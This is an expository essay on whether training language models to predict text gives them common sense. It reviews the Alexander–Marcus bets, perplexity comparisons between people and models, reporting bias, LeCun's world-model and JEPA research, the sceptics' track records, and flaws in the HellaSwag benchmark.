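The second premise, that larger models predict better, is the least disputed when limited to prediction. After GPT-3 appeared in 2020, the essayist Gwern extended it to general ability. *The Scaling Hypothesis* holds that neural networks generalise better and gain new abilities as they take in more data and computing power. Gary Marcus thought the evidence was already against this. In January 2020 he published a list of simple questions that GPT-2 got wrong, and concluded that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. After GPT-3 came out, he and Ernest Davis published another list.

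In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander asked a newer version of GPT-3 some of these questions and reported the results in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* (2022). GPT-2 had failed the first nine questions in this table, and the original GPT-3 had failed the other six.

| Situation | Earlier answer | Answer in June 2022 | Alexander's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trophies on a table, then one more | Five | Three | Right |
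| Four plates with a cookie on each | 24 cookies | Four | Right |
| Keys left in a pub, and the owner goes home | With a genie in England | In the owner's purse | Wrong |
| A bottle breaks and all the water comes out | Drops of beer are left | A third of a litre is left | Wrong |
| Drinking a bottle of hydrochloric acid | You get sick of it | You probably die | Right |
| Dropping an anvil on your foot | It cramps | It bleeds | Unclear |
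| Fluent language of someone from Mykonos | Creole | Greek | Right |
| Fluent language of someone from Trenton | Spanish | Spanish | Unclear |
| Fluent language of someone from Hamburg | English | German | Right |
| A little grape juice gets into cranberry juice | The drinker dies | The drinker takes a sip | Right |
| A table is too wide for a doorway | Saw the door in half | Take off the table's legs | Right |
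| A lawyer has stained trousers and a clean bathing suit | Wears the bathing suit to court | Wears it, with excuses | Half right |
| Jack already has a top | He will get a top | He will like a bottom | Wrong |
| Clothes left at the dry cleaner's | "I have a lot of clothes" | At the dry cleaner's | Right |
| Lemonade stirred with a cigarette | Someone founds a cremation association | Ash makes it bitter | Right |

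Alexander counted between five and seven right out of nine, and 4.5 out of six. He tried similar questions to make sure OpenAI hadn't just added Marcus's examples. The test was informal, and Alexander was the only marker. He described the model only as bigger and more advanced, so changes in training could also have contributed to the improvement.

Alexander's defence of the Trenton answer reveals a difficulty for the whole argument. Trenton is in New Jersey, where people who grew up speaking English don't usually mention that they are fluent in it. If someone from Trenton mentions being fluent in a language, Spanish is a sensible guess. Spanish was therefore a good prediction of what a person would write, but a bad answer to the question Marcus meant to ask. When Alexander reworded the sentence to ask for the person's most likely first language, the model answered English.

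Alexander concluded that failures of this kind tend to disappear within a year or two, so they are poor evidence of a permanent limit. He admitted that this doesn't prove Marcus wrong, because the makers of ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot, could have fixed any particular complaint about it without making it intelligent.

### The $100 bet

The post also announced a bet about image generation. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, often put the right things in a picture but combined them wrongly, for example by putting lipstick on an astronaut when the prompt had asked for it on a fox. Alexander expected slightly better models to fix this. A reader named Vitor replied that a fix would take "an actual internal world model", and that truly solving the problem seemed AI-complete.

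They agreed on five prompts. One described a library scene in stained glass, in which a raven holding a key sits on a woman's shoulder. Another asked for a child on a llama that has a bell on its tail. On 1 June 2025 the best image model available would get ten attempts at each prompt. Alexander would win $100 if, for three of the five prompts, at least one attempt was correct in every detail. Gwern would settle any disagreement.

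Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) describes how the bet was settled. Alexander claimed victory after three months, using pictures from Google's Imagen, but professional raters from the data company Surge accepted the pictures for only one of the five prompts. In January 2024 they accepted DALL-E 3's pictures for two. On the final day of the bet, GPT-4o got all five right, each on the first try, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won.

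Alexander took this as support for his view that matching patterns and understanding are not fundamentally different. He thinks people call pattern matching "understanding" when the patterns are as deep as those people can match. But he reported that GPT-4o failed a longer prompt that required a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven to appear together. He compared the failure to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once.

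In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), Marcus accepted that Alexander had won his bet, but not that AI had mastered the underlying skill of combining parts into a whole. The five prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them or on similar pictures. Marcus found half a dozen new failures within an hour. GPT-4o failed four times in a row to draw a line of five characters that included a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

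The bet shows that Vitor was wrong either about what these prompts required or about whether the technology could provide it. It is much weaker evidence about common sense, because prompts for a five-legged dog or a fox wearing lipstick test whether a model follows odd instructions, and common sense would, if anything, suggest drawing four legs. The bet also can't settle the general question, because a critic can always write a new prompt. A fairer test would use new questions each time and track how hard critics have to work to find failures.

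### A target above human ability

The third premise is about the training goal. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that predicting what someone will write can take more intelligence than writing it. Suppose a web page lists numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The page's author can choose 101 and 103, multiply them, and write down 10,403. A model that has read only "10,403" has to factor the number to predict what comes next, which is far harder than multiplying when the primes are large.

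Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. A scientist who writes the results section of a paper has already seen the results, while the model has to predict them. Authors may spend days on a passage that a model must predict one token at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each. People make mistakes without trying, but predicting exactly which mistakes a stranger will make requires understanding that stranger very well. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who plays an error-prone character without being error-prone herself.

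Yudkowsky concluded that the task is "harder than being an actual human", and commenters objected to the comparison. Whether one task is harder than another depends on how well each has to be done. A person only needs to predict what their eyes will see well enough to get through the day. That is easier than predicting nearly every word on the internet, but no model does that either. He endorsed a more modest reading, in which training keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level. The same is true of chess and of calculating the digits of pi.

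The modest version of the argument is correct, and it shows that models don't have to stop at human ability just because people wrote the training text. But it doesn't establish whether a real network, with limited size and training text, will exceed human ability, or whether the improvements will be in common sense.

In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever how to get good judgement out of a model that has learned to predict ordinary judgement. Sutskever suggested asking the model what a person with great insight and wisdom would do. Even if no such person exists, he said, a model that understands how people's thoughts lead to their actions might be able to extrapolate. The insight would come from the data of regular people, and he thought this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". He had no experiment to support that, and a model could just as easily produce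 text that only sounds wise.

### People against models at guessing the next word

By the time of that interview, models were already better than people at predicting text. An earlier claim that people were better gave them a perplexity of about 12 and GPT-3 one of 20.5. A perplexity of 12 means a predictor is as uncertain as if it were guessing evenly among 12 words each time. But the human figure was a long extrapolation from how natural people found sentences written by much weaker models. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) instead had people and models predict the same kind of web text.

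In the first experiment, 60 people played an online game. Each player saw part of a web page, guessed the next token, saw the right answer, and moved on to the following token. The players made 18,530 guesses in total.

| Predictor | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| People, on average | 29% |
| The seven people with more than 500 guesses each | 26% to 32% |
| GPT-3 | 56% |

Even GPT-Neo-125M, a model with about a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, did better than every player. Some of the gap arose because the players weren't used to the way models divide text into tokens, which put them at an unfair disadvantage. The gap shrank considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole-word tokens, though that also removed many rare names, which models are good at predicting. Another research group had found a smaller gap with a podcast transcript, where 50 people together got 28% and GPT-2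 got 36%.

A single best guess leaves out how confident the predictor is, which is what training actually penalises. People can't quickly give a probability for each of 50,000 tokens, so the second experiment asked for comparisons. Players saw a passage and two possible next tokens, the real one and one that GPT-2 had generated, and chose one of 11 probabilities from 1% to 99% that the first was real. These answers give ratios, and from enough ratios one can work out a probability:

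p(real token) = 1 ÷ (sum, over all possible tokens, of that token's probability ÷ the real token's probability)

Suppose a player thinks that "hole" is four times as likely as "mark" and eight times as likely as "dent", and that nothing else is possible. The player's probability for "hole" is then 1 ÷ (1 + 1/4 + 1/8), or about 73%. Asking about every token would take far too long, so the researchers asked mainly about tokens to which GPT-2 gave a high probability and adjusted the sum to correct for this.

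People again did worse than the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. This result is less reliable because it comes from 54 people and 120 passages, some players found the scoring confusing, and people are bad at expressing their confidence as a number. Shlegeris and colleagues say they have reasonable evidence that human perplexity is high, but no precise measure of it.

### Why better prediction need not mean better reasoning

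GPT-2 and GPT-3 were thus better than people at predicting text, the task they were trained on, but in 2020 they still lacked common sense that a child has. GPT-2 generated text that put 24 cookies on four plates, and GPT-3 generated text in which grape juice killed someone.

Shlegeris and colleagues explain this by the difference between predicting and writing. A person can write well by finding one sensible way to continue, but a predictor has to spread its probability over all the likely ones. Its predictions improve with any knowledge that shifts the odds, including knowledge of rare surnames, a website's standard layout, and a writer's fondness for semicolons. None of this helps with commonsense questions such as where the keys are. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) notes that the comparison with people may partly reflect how much general knowledge models can store, and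 that good predictors may still be poor at planning.

A large improvement in common sense can barely change a model's average penalty. Suppose one token in 1,000 depends on an everyday inference, and a model improves its probability for those tokens from 0.25, which is equivalent to guessing among four options, to 0.9. The penalty on each of those tokens falls by 1.28, but the average penalty falls by only 0.0013, and slightly better guesses about punctuation could lower it by as much.

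Defenders can use the same calculation to argue that once a model has learned the layout and the surnames, it has less to gain from them, so further improvement has to come increasingly from the hard tokens. This is plausible, and it fits how models failed Marcus's questions at first and later answered them correctly. But it doesn't show how soon improvement will come from the hard tokens that depend on everyday common sense, since predicting the output of a computer program or the next line of a proof is hard too.

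### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Sutskever has become more cautious. In November 2025, he told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He said that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and avoids mistakes that models make. His example was a coding model that fixes one bug by introducing a second, then fixes the second by bringing back the first. He also noted that the supply of training text is finite, and doubted that making models 100 times larger would transform everything. He still expected very capable AI, but thought it would require new research.

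Others still hold the original view. Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that people who dismiss models as mere predictors are confusing two levels of description. At the level where a model is a next-token predictor, a person is also a predictor of their next sensory input. This is a good answer to the claim that a predictor can't have common sense, but it gives no reason to think that every good predictor will have it.

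The newest defence comes from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he writes that most modern AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. He also published OpenAI's record of prediction penalties since GPT-3.5, measured before any later training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the average penalty was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems when it fell to about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability for the correct token rose from about 37% to 47%.

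The improvement has also sped up. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the penalty fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the figures as confirmation that pretraining still brings gains. They count against any claim made in 2025 that the second premise had stopped holding. But OpenAI's test uses the company's own computer code, and a model can get much better at predicting code without learning anything about carrots or wine glasses.

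Prediction is also no longer the only source of a model's ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that the penalty helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But the penalty leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. Kaplan, a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, published figures that show how much this can matter. According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have nearly the same penalty, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability.

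Reinforcement learning helps the defenders' conclusion because it can reward answers that are better than anything in the training text. But it also weakens their argument, because better prediction no longer accounts for the whole improvement. Developers can apply reinforcement learning most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and no program can check a commonsense judgment, such as whether someone should have poured the wine, in the same way.

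## The case that text-trained models lack common sense

Most critics accept that language models predict text very well, but doubt that a machine can get common sense by learning to do so. Some argue that text leaves out what everyone knows, others that fluent answers can come from patterns in the wording, and others that people learn common sense by watching and handling things. These arguments imply different failures, so one can be wrong while the others hold.

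### What writers leave out

Writers tend to leave out the obvious, a habit called reporting bias. Gordon and Van Durme (2013) demonstrated it in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, using Google's counts of words and phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006.

| Word or phrase | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| murdered | 2,843,529 |
| breathed | 725,034 |
| hugged | 610,040 |
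| blinked | 390,692 |
| was late | 368,922 |
| was on time | 23,997 |

A program that treated these counts as real-world frequencies would estimate that murder is four times as common as breathing. Gordon and Van Durme compared the text with official figures for crashes. In the United States in 2006, motorcycles crashed about once every 122,000 miles and planes about once every 80 million miles, but the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

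They attribute the bias to the way people communicate. Writers tell readers only what they need to know, so they don't mention that a man has two legs, or that someone who paid for a book owned it afterward. Writers also focus on what readers care about, so they report how many houses a forest fire destroyed but not how many chipmunks it killed. Some knowledge, such as that an object can't be in two places at once, hardly ever appears in writing because people have it before they can talk.

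If this argument is right, models should do worst on facts so ordinary that nobody states them, and their mistakes should favour newsworthy things over ordinary ones. Training on more text of the same kind shouldn't help much.

The bias does less harm to a language model than to a program that counts words, because the model learns which words are likely in a given context. "Breathed" is rarer in text than "murdered", but it is a much better guess after "The swimmer came up to the surface, opened her mouth and". Context doesn't help, though, when people mention something only if it is unusual. For example, a writer may mention a banana's colour because the banana is green.

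Vered Shwartz and Yejin Choi tested early language models for reporting bias in 2020. The models were better than word counts at judging ordinary actions that people seldom mention, but they overestimated how likely very rare ones were. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that the colours models predicted for objects were closer to those mentioned in text than to people's judgements. On average, the models exaggerated the text's bias by 5.23% for objects with a single colour and 6.26% for objects with several. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022) repeated the colour test on much larger models, including GPT-3, and found that they came closer to human judgements than the small ones had. This is evidence against the prediction that more training of the same kind wouldn't help.

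One likely reason is that text reveals ordinary facts indirectly. Gordon and Van Durme gave examples in 2013:

- "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break.
- "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep every day.
- "Both my legs hurt" implies that people have two legs.
- "The tree had no branches" implies that trees usually have some.

A model that expects a dropped glass to break can better predict the words after "She dropped the glass, but", so training favours that expectation. GPT-3 has generated millions of statements about everyday events, most of them acceptable, which suggests that models learn a lot this way. Reporting bias is therefore a better explanation for older models' mistakes than an argument for a permanent limit. Such a limit remains most plausible for what people learn before they can talk.

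### Fluent answers without a model of the situation

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis raise a different objection, that even if the necessary facts are in the text, a system may answer from patterns in the wording without working out what is going on. In *Open letter responding to Yann LeCun*, Marcus quotes what their 2015 review said about programs that gathered knowledge from the web. They thought it remarkable how far a program could get by "just relying on patterns of words", but doubted that this would be enough.

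Suppose someone puts a marble in a cup, turns the cup upside down on a table, and then carries the cup to a shelf. Anyone who pictures the scene knows that the marble fell out and is still on the table. But in most stories, things in cups go where the cups go, which suggests that the marble is on the shelf. That answer would be right if the cup had a lid.

If the argument is right, models should keep giving the familiar answer after a small change to the question has made it wrong, and they should change their answers when someone rewords a question without changing the situation. Recent experiments test the first prediction by asking models whether to walk or drive to a car wash.

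Choi made a related point in a 2023 TED talk, calling AI "incredibly smart and shockingly stupid". She had told GPT-4 that five pieces of clothing took five hours to dry in the sun, and asked how long 30 would take. Its answer was 30 hours. Clothes on a line dry at the same time, but the question looks like a school arithmetic problem in which more items take more time.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, offers an explanation for this unevenness in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). He says developers train models on experts' answers to common questions but can never cover the endless supply of uncommon ones. When a user asks an uncommon question, a system that had seemed brilliant "suddenly looks totally stupid".

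In *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument*, Marcus denies having said that networks store their training texts, and describes "pastiche", his word for what they produce, as an analogy. He also points out that the same error can have many causes. A model once falsely said that he had a pet chicken named Henrietta, and he thinks this has little in common with a person forgetting where the car keys are.

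That warning also applies to the critics' examples. GPT-4 may have got the clothes-drying question wrong because it had no usable knowledge of drying, or because it had the knowledge but treated the question as arithmetic. A single answer, right or wrong, can't distinguish between these possibilities, so researchers need sets of questions that vary one detail at a time.

### Whether longer reasoning answers the objection

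One reply is that, before giving a number, a model that reasons at length can recognize that clothes dry side by side. Such models no longer fail on many of the older examples.

Marcus thinks the reply fails. His 2025 essay *A knockout blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, cites work by the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati showing that the reasoning a model writes doesn't always match what it does. The essay's main evidence is a study by Apple researchers, *The Illusion of Thinking*, which used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Reasoning models solved it with a few discs but failed completely with more. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus calls the study "unfairly maligned" and claims that later work has vindicated it.

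The breakdown reveals less than it seems to, because the puzzle mostly tests long, error-free execution. A puzzle with n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten. A player who gets each move right 99% of the time, and never corrects a mistake, will finish the three-disc puzzle 93% of the time and the ten-disc puzzle about once in 29,000 attempts. Accuracy can therefore fall sharply even if the player understands the rules equally well in both cases, and a person with plenty of common sense could easily fail the puzzle.

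Kambhampati's finding also doesn't rule out that reasoning is useful, since written reasoning can be a poor record of how a model reached its answer and still make the answer more accurate. A more serious limit is that the model must identify which unstated fact matters. If its reasoning never accounts for the cup being upside down, more steps will only build on the mistake.

### LeCun's case for learning by watching

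In a January 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yann LeCun said that babies learn an enormous amount about the world in their first months, mostly by observation, since they can hardly act. He thinks this knowledge may be the basis of common sense.

A model of the world would explain why a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. A beginner on a cliff road already knows what will happen if the car turns towards the edge. A system that learns only by trial and error, without such a model, would have to go over the edge thousands of times to learn this. LeCun said that the most intelligent AI systems of the time had less common sense than a house cat.

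Infants also learn by acting. LeCun describes eight-month-olds in high chairs who throw their toys on the floor and watch them fall. He regards this as an experiment on gravity. A helium balloon then fascinates them because, unlike the toys, it doesn't fall.

He also has an argument from quantity, which Yang (2026), in *Yann LeCun: AI Trained Only on Text Can Never Reach Human-Level Intelligence*, a Chinese news report from November, sets out:

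- A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each. That is 60 to 90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds to 100.
- A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second. That comes to about 115 terabytes.

A small child has already taken in 115 terabytes of data by sight, as much as the largest models get from nearly all the public text on the internet. But bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, while a sentence can report the result of years of work. Children born blind also acquire common sense without any visual data, though they explore by touch and movement. The comparison is therefore a better argument for experience of the world in general than for video.

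If LeCun is right, language models should do worse with physical situations than with verbal ones. They should have trouble predicting how objects will push, block or spill in unfamiliar arrangements, and should need far more practice than a child to learn a new physical task. Systems trained on video should overtake them on physical tasks like these.

### Predicting embeddings instead of tokens

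LeCun wants machines to learn a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an action. A machine with a good world model can simulate different actions and choose the one that leads to its goal.

LeCun thinks the obvious way to learn common sense, predicting video as language models predict text, fails because video has too many possible outcomes. After "The cat is chasing the", a language model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary. No one can list every possible next frame of a video, and many details, such as how each leaf on a tree will move in the wind, are unpredictable anyway.

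His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It converts each frame into an embedding, a list of numbers that can leave out details, and predicts the next embedding. A recent example is the system in *LeWorldModel* (2026). *JEPA-x* (2026) describes how it learns:

1. A network called the encoder turns each video frame into an embedding.
2. A second network, the predictor, takes the recent embeddings and an action, and predicts the embedding of the next frame.
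3. The encoder processes the real next frame.
4. Training adjusts both networks to reduce this quantity:

loss = (distance between predicted and real embeddings)² + β × collapse penalty

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, the predictor outputs (5, 2), and the encoder turns the real next frame into (5, 1.5). The squared distance is 0.25. If the encoder has learned to ignore leaves, their movement in the wind doesn't change this distance.

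If the encoder ignored its input and turned every frame into (0, 0), the predictions would be perfect but useless. Researchers call this collapse. The penalty discourages it by pushing the embeddings to spread out evenly in all directions, and β sets the penalty's weight. To plan, the system encodes its goal, runs possible action sequences through the predictor, and compares the predicted results with the goal.

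LeCun sees the same principle in science. The gas law predicts pressure from temperature and volume without tracking individual molecules. Language arguably works this way too, since "the glass fell and broke" leaves out the unpredictable details. A language model thus starts from abstractions that people have made, but it also lacks the details they left out.

### Models that also train on pictures

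An easy reply to LeCun is that developers now train the leading models on images and video as well as text. A model trained on thousands of images of bananas can learn that bananas are yellow even if no writer mentions it.

LeCun answers by criticizing the method developers typically use, which is to cut pictures into small squares, turn each square into the same kind of input as a word, and train one very large model on everything. "Frankly, it doesn't work that well," he told Manyika, arguing that the model still has to predict details that nobody could. The dispute then shifts from whether models have seen the world to how much they learn from seeing it, which tests of physical and visual understanding can measure.

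### What LeCun's company has built

LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for about 12 years, argued in July 2026 that language models are useful but won't lead to real intelligence, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). Dina also reports that he told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving. IBM reports that his company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment. The company says it is developing world models for robotics, industrial control, healthcare and wearable devices.

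The research began at Meta. According to Sacra's investment profile *AMI Labs*, V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, learned from over a million hours of internet video. It could plan a robot's movements without practising the task first. French Tech Journal's *V-JEPA 2.1* describes earlier JEPA systems as "notoriously fragile", and LeWorldModel was an attempt to make their training simpler and more stable.

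Results so far are modest. According to French Tech Journal, an AMI robot planner succeeded in 70% of tasks that involved picking up an object and putting it elsewhere, without additional training data. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) found that research papers from LeCun's circle in May supported the idea of predicting embeddings but showed that current models are brittle. *Asleep at the Wheel* (2026) tested whether V-JEPA 2's prediction errors could identify driving footage worth reviewing, and reported limitations.

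AMI's progress is hard to judge. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, calls AMI a leading example of secrecy in the field. LeCun has long said that unpublished work doesn't count as research. The public results show that the method can work for robots, but moving objects correctly 70% of the time doesn't show that a planner has better common sense than a language model.

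### How the sceptics' predictions have turned out

LeCun and Marcus have both made claims specific enough to check.

| Date | Who | Claim | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | LeCun | No model will learn from text that an object moves with the table it sits on | Failed |
| March 2022 | Marcus | Deep learning is hitting a wall | Failed for pretraining |
| October 2023 | Marcus | No amount of data will make models truly understand multiplication | Failed as a guide to mathematical ability |
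| March 2024 | LeCun | Models that pass exams still can't learn to drive or clear a table as fast as young people do | Probably still true |
| March 2024 | LeCun | Models that only predict the next token won't lead to superhuman intelligence | Undecided |
| June 2025 | Marcus | Image generators will still fail odd prompts at the end of 2027 | Not yet due |
| December 2025 | Marcus | Language models will probably never bring the promised revolution | Undecided |

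LeCun's prediction about the table is the clearest failure. He said that no text explains what happens to an object when someone pushes the table under it, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. GPT-4 could answer such questions the following year. LeCun may have been right that hardly anyone writes this down, but he underestimated how much a model could infer from other text.

Marcus's claim about a wall seemed more plausible for a time. He noted in the *Knockout blow* essay that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had conceded in late 2024 the point about pretraining. OpenAI's 2026 figures on prediction now count strongly against the claim.

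Marcus's claim about multiplication rested on weak evidence. *Math is hard* (Marcus, 2023) discussed a model with 2 billion parameters that still often multiplied wrongly after training on 50 million arithmetic examples. AI systems have since solved open mathematical problems. If he means only that they don't "truly" understand multiplication, his claim doesn't help predict what they can do.

The sceptics have a stronger case on how efficiently models learn. In *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, from March 2024, LeCun asks why systems that pass exams can't learn in one attempt to fill a dishwasher, as a ten-year-old can. Ilya Sutskever, long a leading defender of learning from text, now agrees with the sceptics on this point.

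The two undecided claims are harder to check because neither LeCun nor Marcus set a date or a test. LeCun's claim comes from the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, and Marcus's comes from Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). Marcus also disputes LeCun's record as a sceptic. In *The false glorification of Yann LeCun*, Marcus says that LeCun was still promoting Meta's language models as "amazing work" in November 2022 and turned against the technology only after ChatGPT's success.

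LeCun and Marcus have both since said they meant a "pure LLM" (large language model), French Tech Journal reports. LeCun uses the term for a model that produces one token after another without searching among possible answers. In Antithesis' 2026 *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, Marcus argues that companies have quietly added symbolic methods (explicit rules and programs) to products such as Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. He sees this as support for his long-held view that neural networks need such help.

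He may be right, but a limit on pure language models is weak evidence of a limit on products that combine them with search, tools and training on pictures. Unless critics specify in advance which additions mean a system no longer counts as a pure language model, they can also exclude any system that succeeds from their claim.

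## Whether benchmark scores measure common sense

AI systems now score about as well as people on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and similar benchmarks. That would be strong evidence of common sense if the scores measured it, but three problems can separate the score from the ability:

- A question can be faulty. In one HellaSwag item, a man is sitting on a roof, and the model has to choose what he does next. The official answer is that he starts pulling up roofing, but one of the "wrong" answers is that he is ripping off tiles. A sensible person could choose either.
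- An annotation artifact can give the answer away. In another HellaSwag item, a woman bends down and grabs a barbell. One wrong ending is that she "swings and lands in her arms", which makes no sense in any story. A program can reject it without reading about the barbell.
- Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers. Hector Levesque's sentence about the trophy and the suitcase appears all over the web, so a model may simply remember what "it" refers to.

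Artifacts and contamination raise scores. Faulty questions can raise or lower them. A good model loses a point when the official answer is wrong, but a garbled wrong option makes the question easier.

A benchmark without these problems could still test the wrong thing. Ernest Davis's 2023 survey covered more than a hundred commonsense benchmarks. *Dialectical language model evaluation* (Cohn and Hernández-Orallo, 2023) lists his criteria for common sense, which include that it concerns general facts rather than particular people or places and that schools don't teach it. Davis concluded that many of the benchmarks "do not at all respect these boundaries" and that many include obscure encyclopedic facts. By his standard, Gary Marcus's question about which language someone from Mykonos speaks is a geography question.

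### Errors in HellaSwag

In *What the HellaSwag?* (2025), Chizhov, Nee and colleagues used Anthropic's AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check all 10,042 questions in HellaSwag's public validation set. They gave it the official answers, so it didn't have to solve the questions itself.

| Problem | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| At least one wrong ending is nonsense | 84.5% |
| The passage has grammatical errors or typos | 39.7% |
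| At least one wrong ending has grammatical errors or typos | 39.4% |
| Another ending is as good as the official answer | 21.1% |
| The official answer has grammatical errors or typos | 6.1% |
| No ending is plausible | 4.1% |
| The official answer is wrong | 3.7% |

The questions from video captions, about a third of the total, are much worse than those from WikiHow. Claude found language errors in 95.7% of the video-caption passages and 12.9% of the WikiHow ones. Part of this difference may come from the format, because the video-caption passages typically stop mid-sentence and leave the ending to complete it.

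The 21.1% figure, which would be the most damaging, is probably too high. If a fifth of the questions had two equally good answers, people would choose the official one about half the time on those questions and lose about ten points overall. But the majority vote of five workers matched the official answer on 95.6% of the questions they saw. In a revised version of the study, which used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the checker, two people also examined 100 questions. Their lists of equally good endings overlapped by only 0.07, where 1 would mean identical lists. Chizhov and colleagues judged this category too subjective and left it out of further analysis.

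Clearer errors do affect scores. Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model from Alibaba, got 84% of all the questions right, but only 59% of those with an incoherent official answer. It got 86% right when a wrong ending contained language errors.

### Choosing an answer without the question

Zellers's group found artifacts in SWAG, HellaSwag's predecessor, by showing a model only the endings. Li, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, ran the same check on four later benchmarks with DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher, one of the largest models of its time.

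| Benchmark | Chance | Options only | With the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 57.0% | 79.1% |
| Physical IQA | 50% | 73.2% | 80.5% |
| Social IQA | 33.3% | 36.3% | 50.2% |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 50.8% | 71.1% |

On Physical IQA, Gopher scored only seven points higher when given the goal and both solutions than when given the solutions alone. On WinoGrande and Social IQA, the answer choices alone revealed almost nothing about which one was correct.

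Larger models were also better at choosing the right answer without seeing the question. On HellaSwag, the options-only score rose from 25.8% for a model with 44 million parameters to 57.0% for Gopher. Li, Kuncoro and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should compare a model's full score with its options-only score, not just with chance. This reduces Gopher's lead on HellaSwag from 54 points to 22. They also found that changing the wording of the prompt or the scoring formula could move a score by up to 19 points, even though neither has much to do with common sense.

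Chizhov and colleagues ran a similar test on HellaSwag with ten newer models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. They removed the passage and kept only the opening words of the sentence to be completed, if there were any. In 68% of cases on average, the models chose the same ending as they had with the passage. Replacing the passage with the meaningless filler text "Lorem ipsum" had a similar effect.

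A model can keep most of its choices when the passage is missing and still benefit a lot from having it. Qwen 2.5 32B kept 71% of its choices without the passage, but its accuracy fell from 84% to 62%. The 68% includes questions that a model got wrong both times, so subtracting it from 100% doesn't give the passage's contribution to the score.

Models can use the length of an ending as a clue. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, got 72% of the questions right when the correct ending was the longest and 59% when a wrong ending was the longest.

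Some choices made without the passage do draw on everyday knowledge, such as rejecting an ending because people don't eat on ladders. The options-only test can't distinguish the use of such knowledge from an ability to spot bad machine-written prose. In both cases, the model hasn't worked out what would follow from the events in the passage, which is what HellaSwag is supposed to test.

### How Chizhov and colleagues made GoldenSwag

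Chizhov and colleagues then removed the questions they considered unsound:

1. They dropped questions with nonsense or bad grammar in the passage or the correct ending, and those with bad grammar in a wrong ending.
2. They dropped questions where Claude disagreed with the official answer, found another ending equally good, or found no ending plausible. They also dropped the few that it refused to discuss on ethical grounds, such as questions about making weapons.
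3. They dropped questions whose longest and shortest endings differed in length by more than 30%. If the longest ending was the correct one, the limit was 15%.
4. They dropped questions that at least seven of their ten models had answered correctly without the passage.

GoldenSwag is a subset of 1,525 HellaSwag questions, 15.2% of the original set. Larger models scored higher on it than on HellaSwag, while smaller models scored lower. Without the passage, the smaller models did worse than chance.

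That last result is less impressive than it sounds, because the fourth step had removed the questions these models could answer without the passage. A fair check would use models that had no part in the filtering. The second step also relied on Claude's judgement of which endings were equally good, so it may have thrown out many sound questions.

### Memorised questions

Contamination is harder to measure because outsiders usually can't search a commercial model's training data. Cohn and Hernández-Orallo suggest that when a model may have seen the questions, a right answer is weak evidence of ability, but a wrong answer is still informative.

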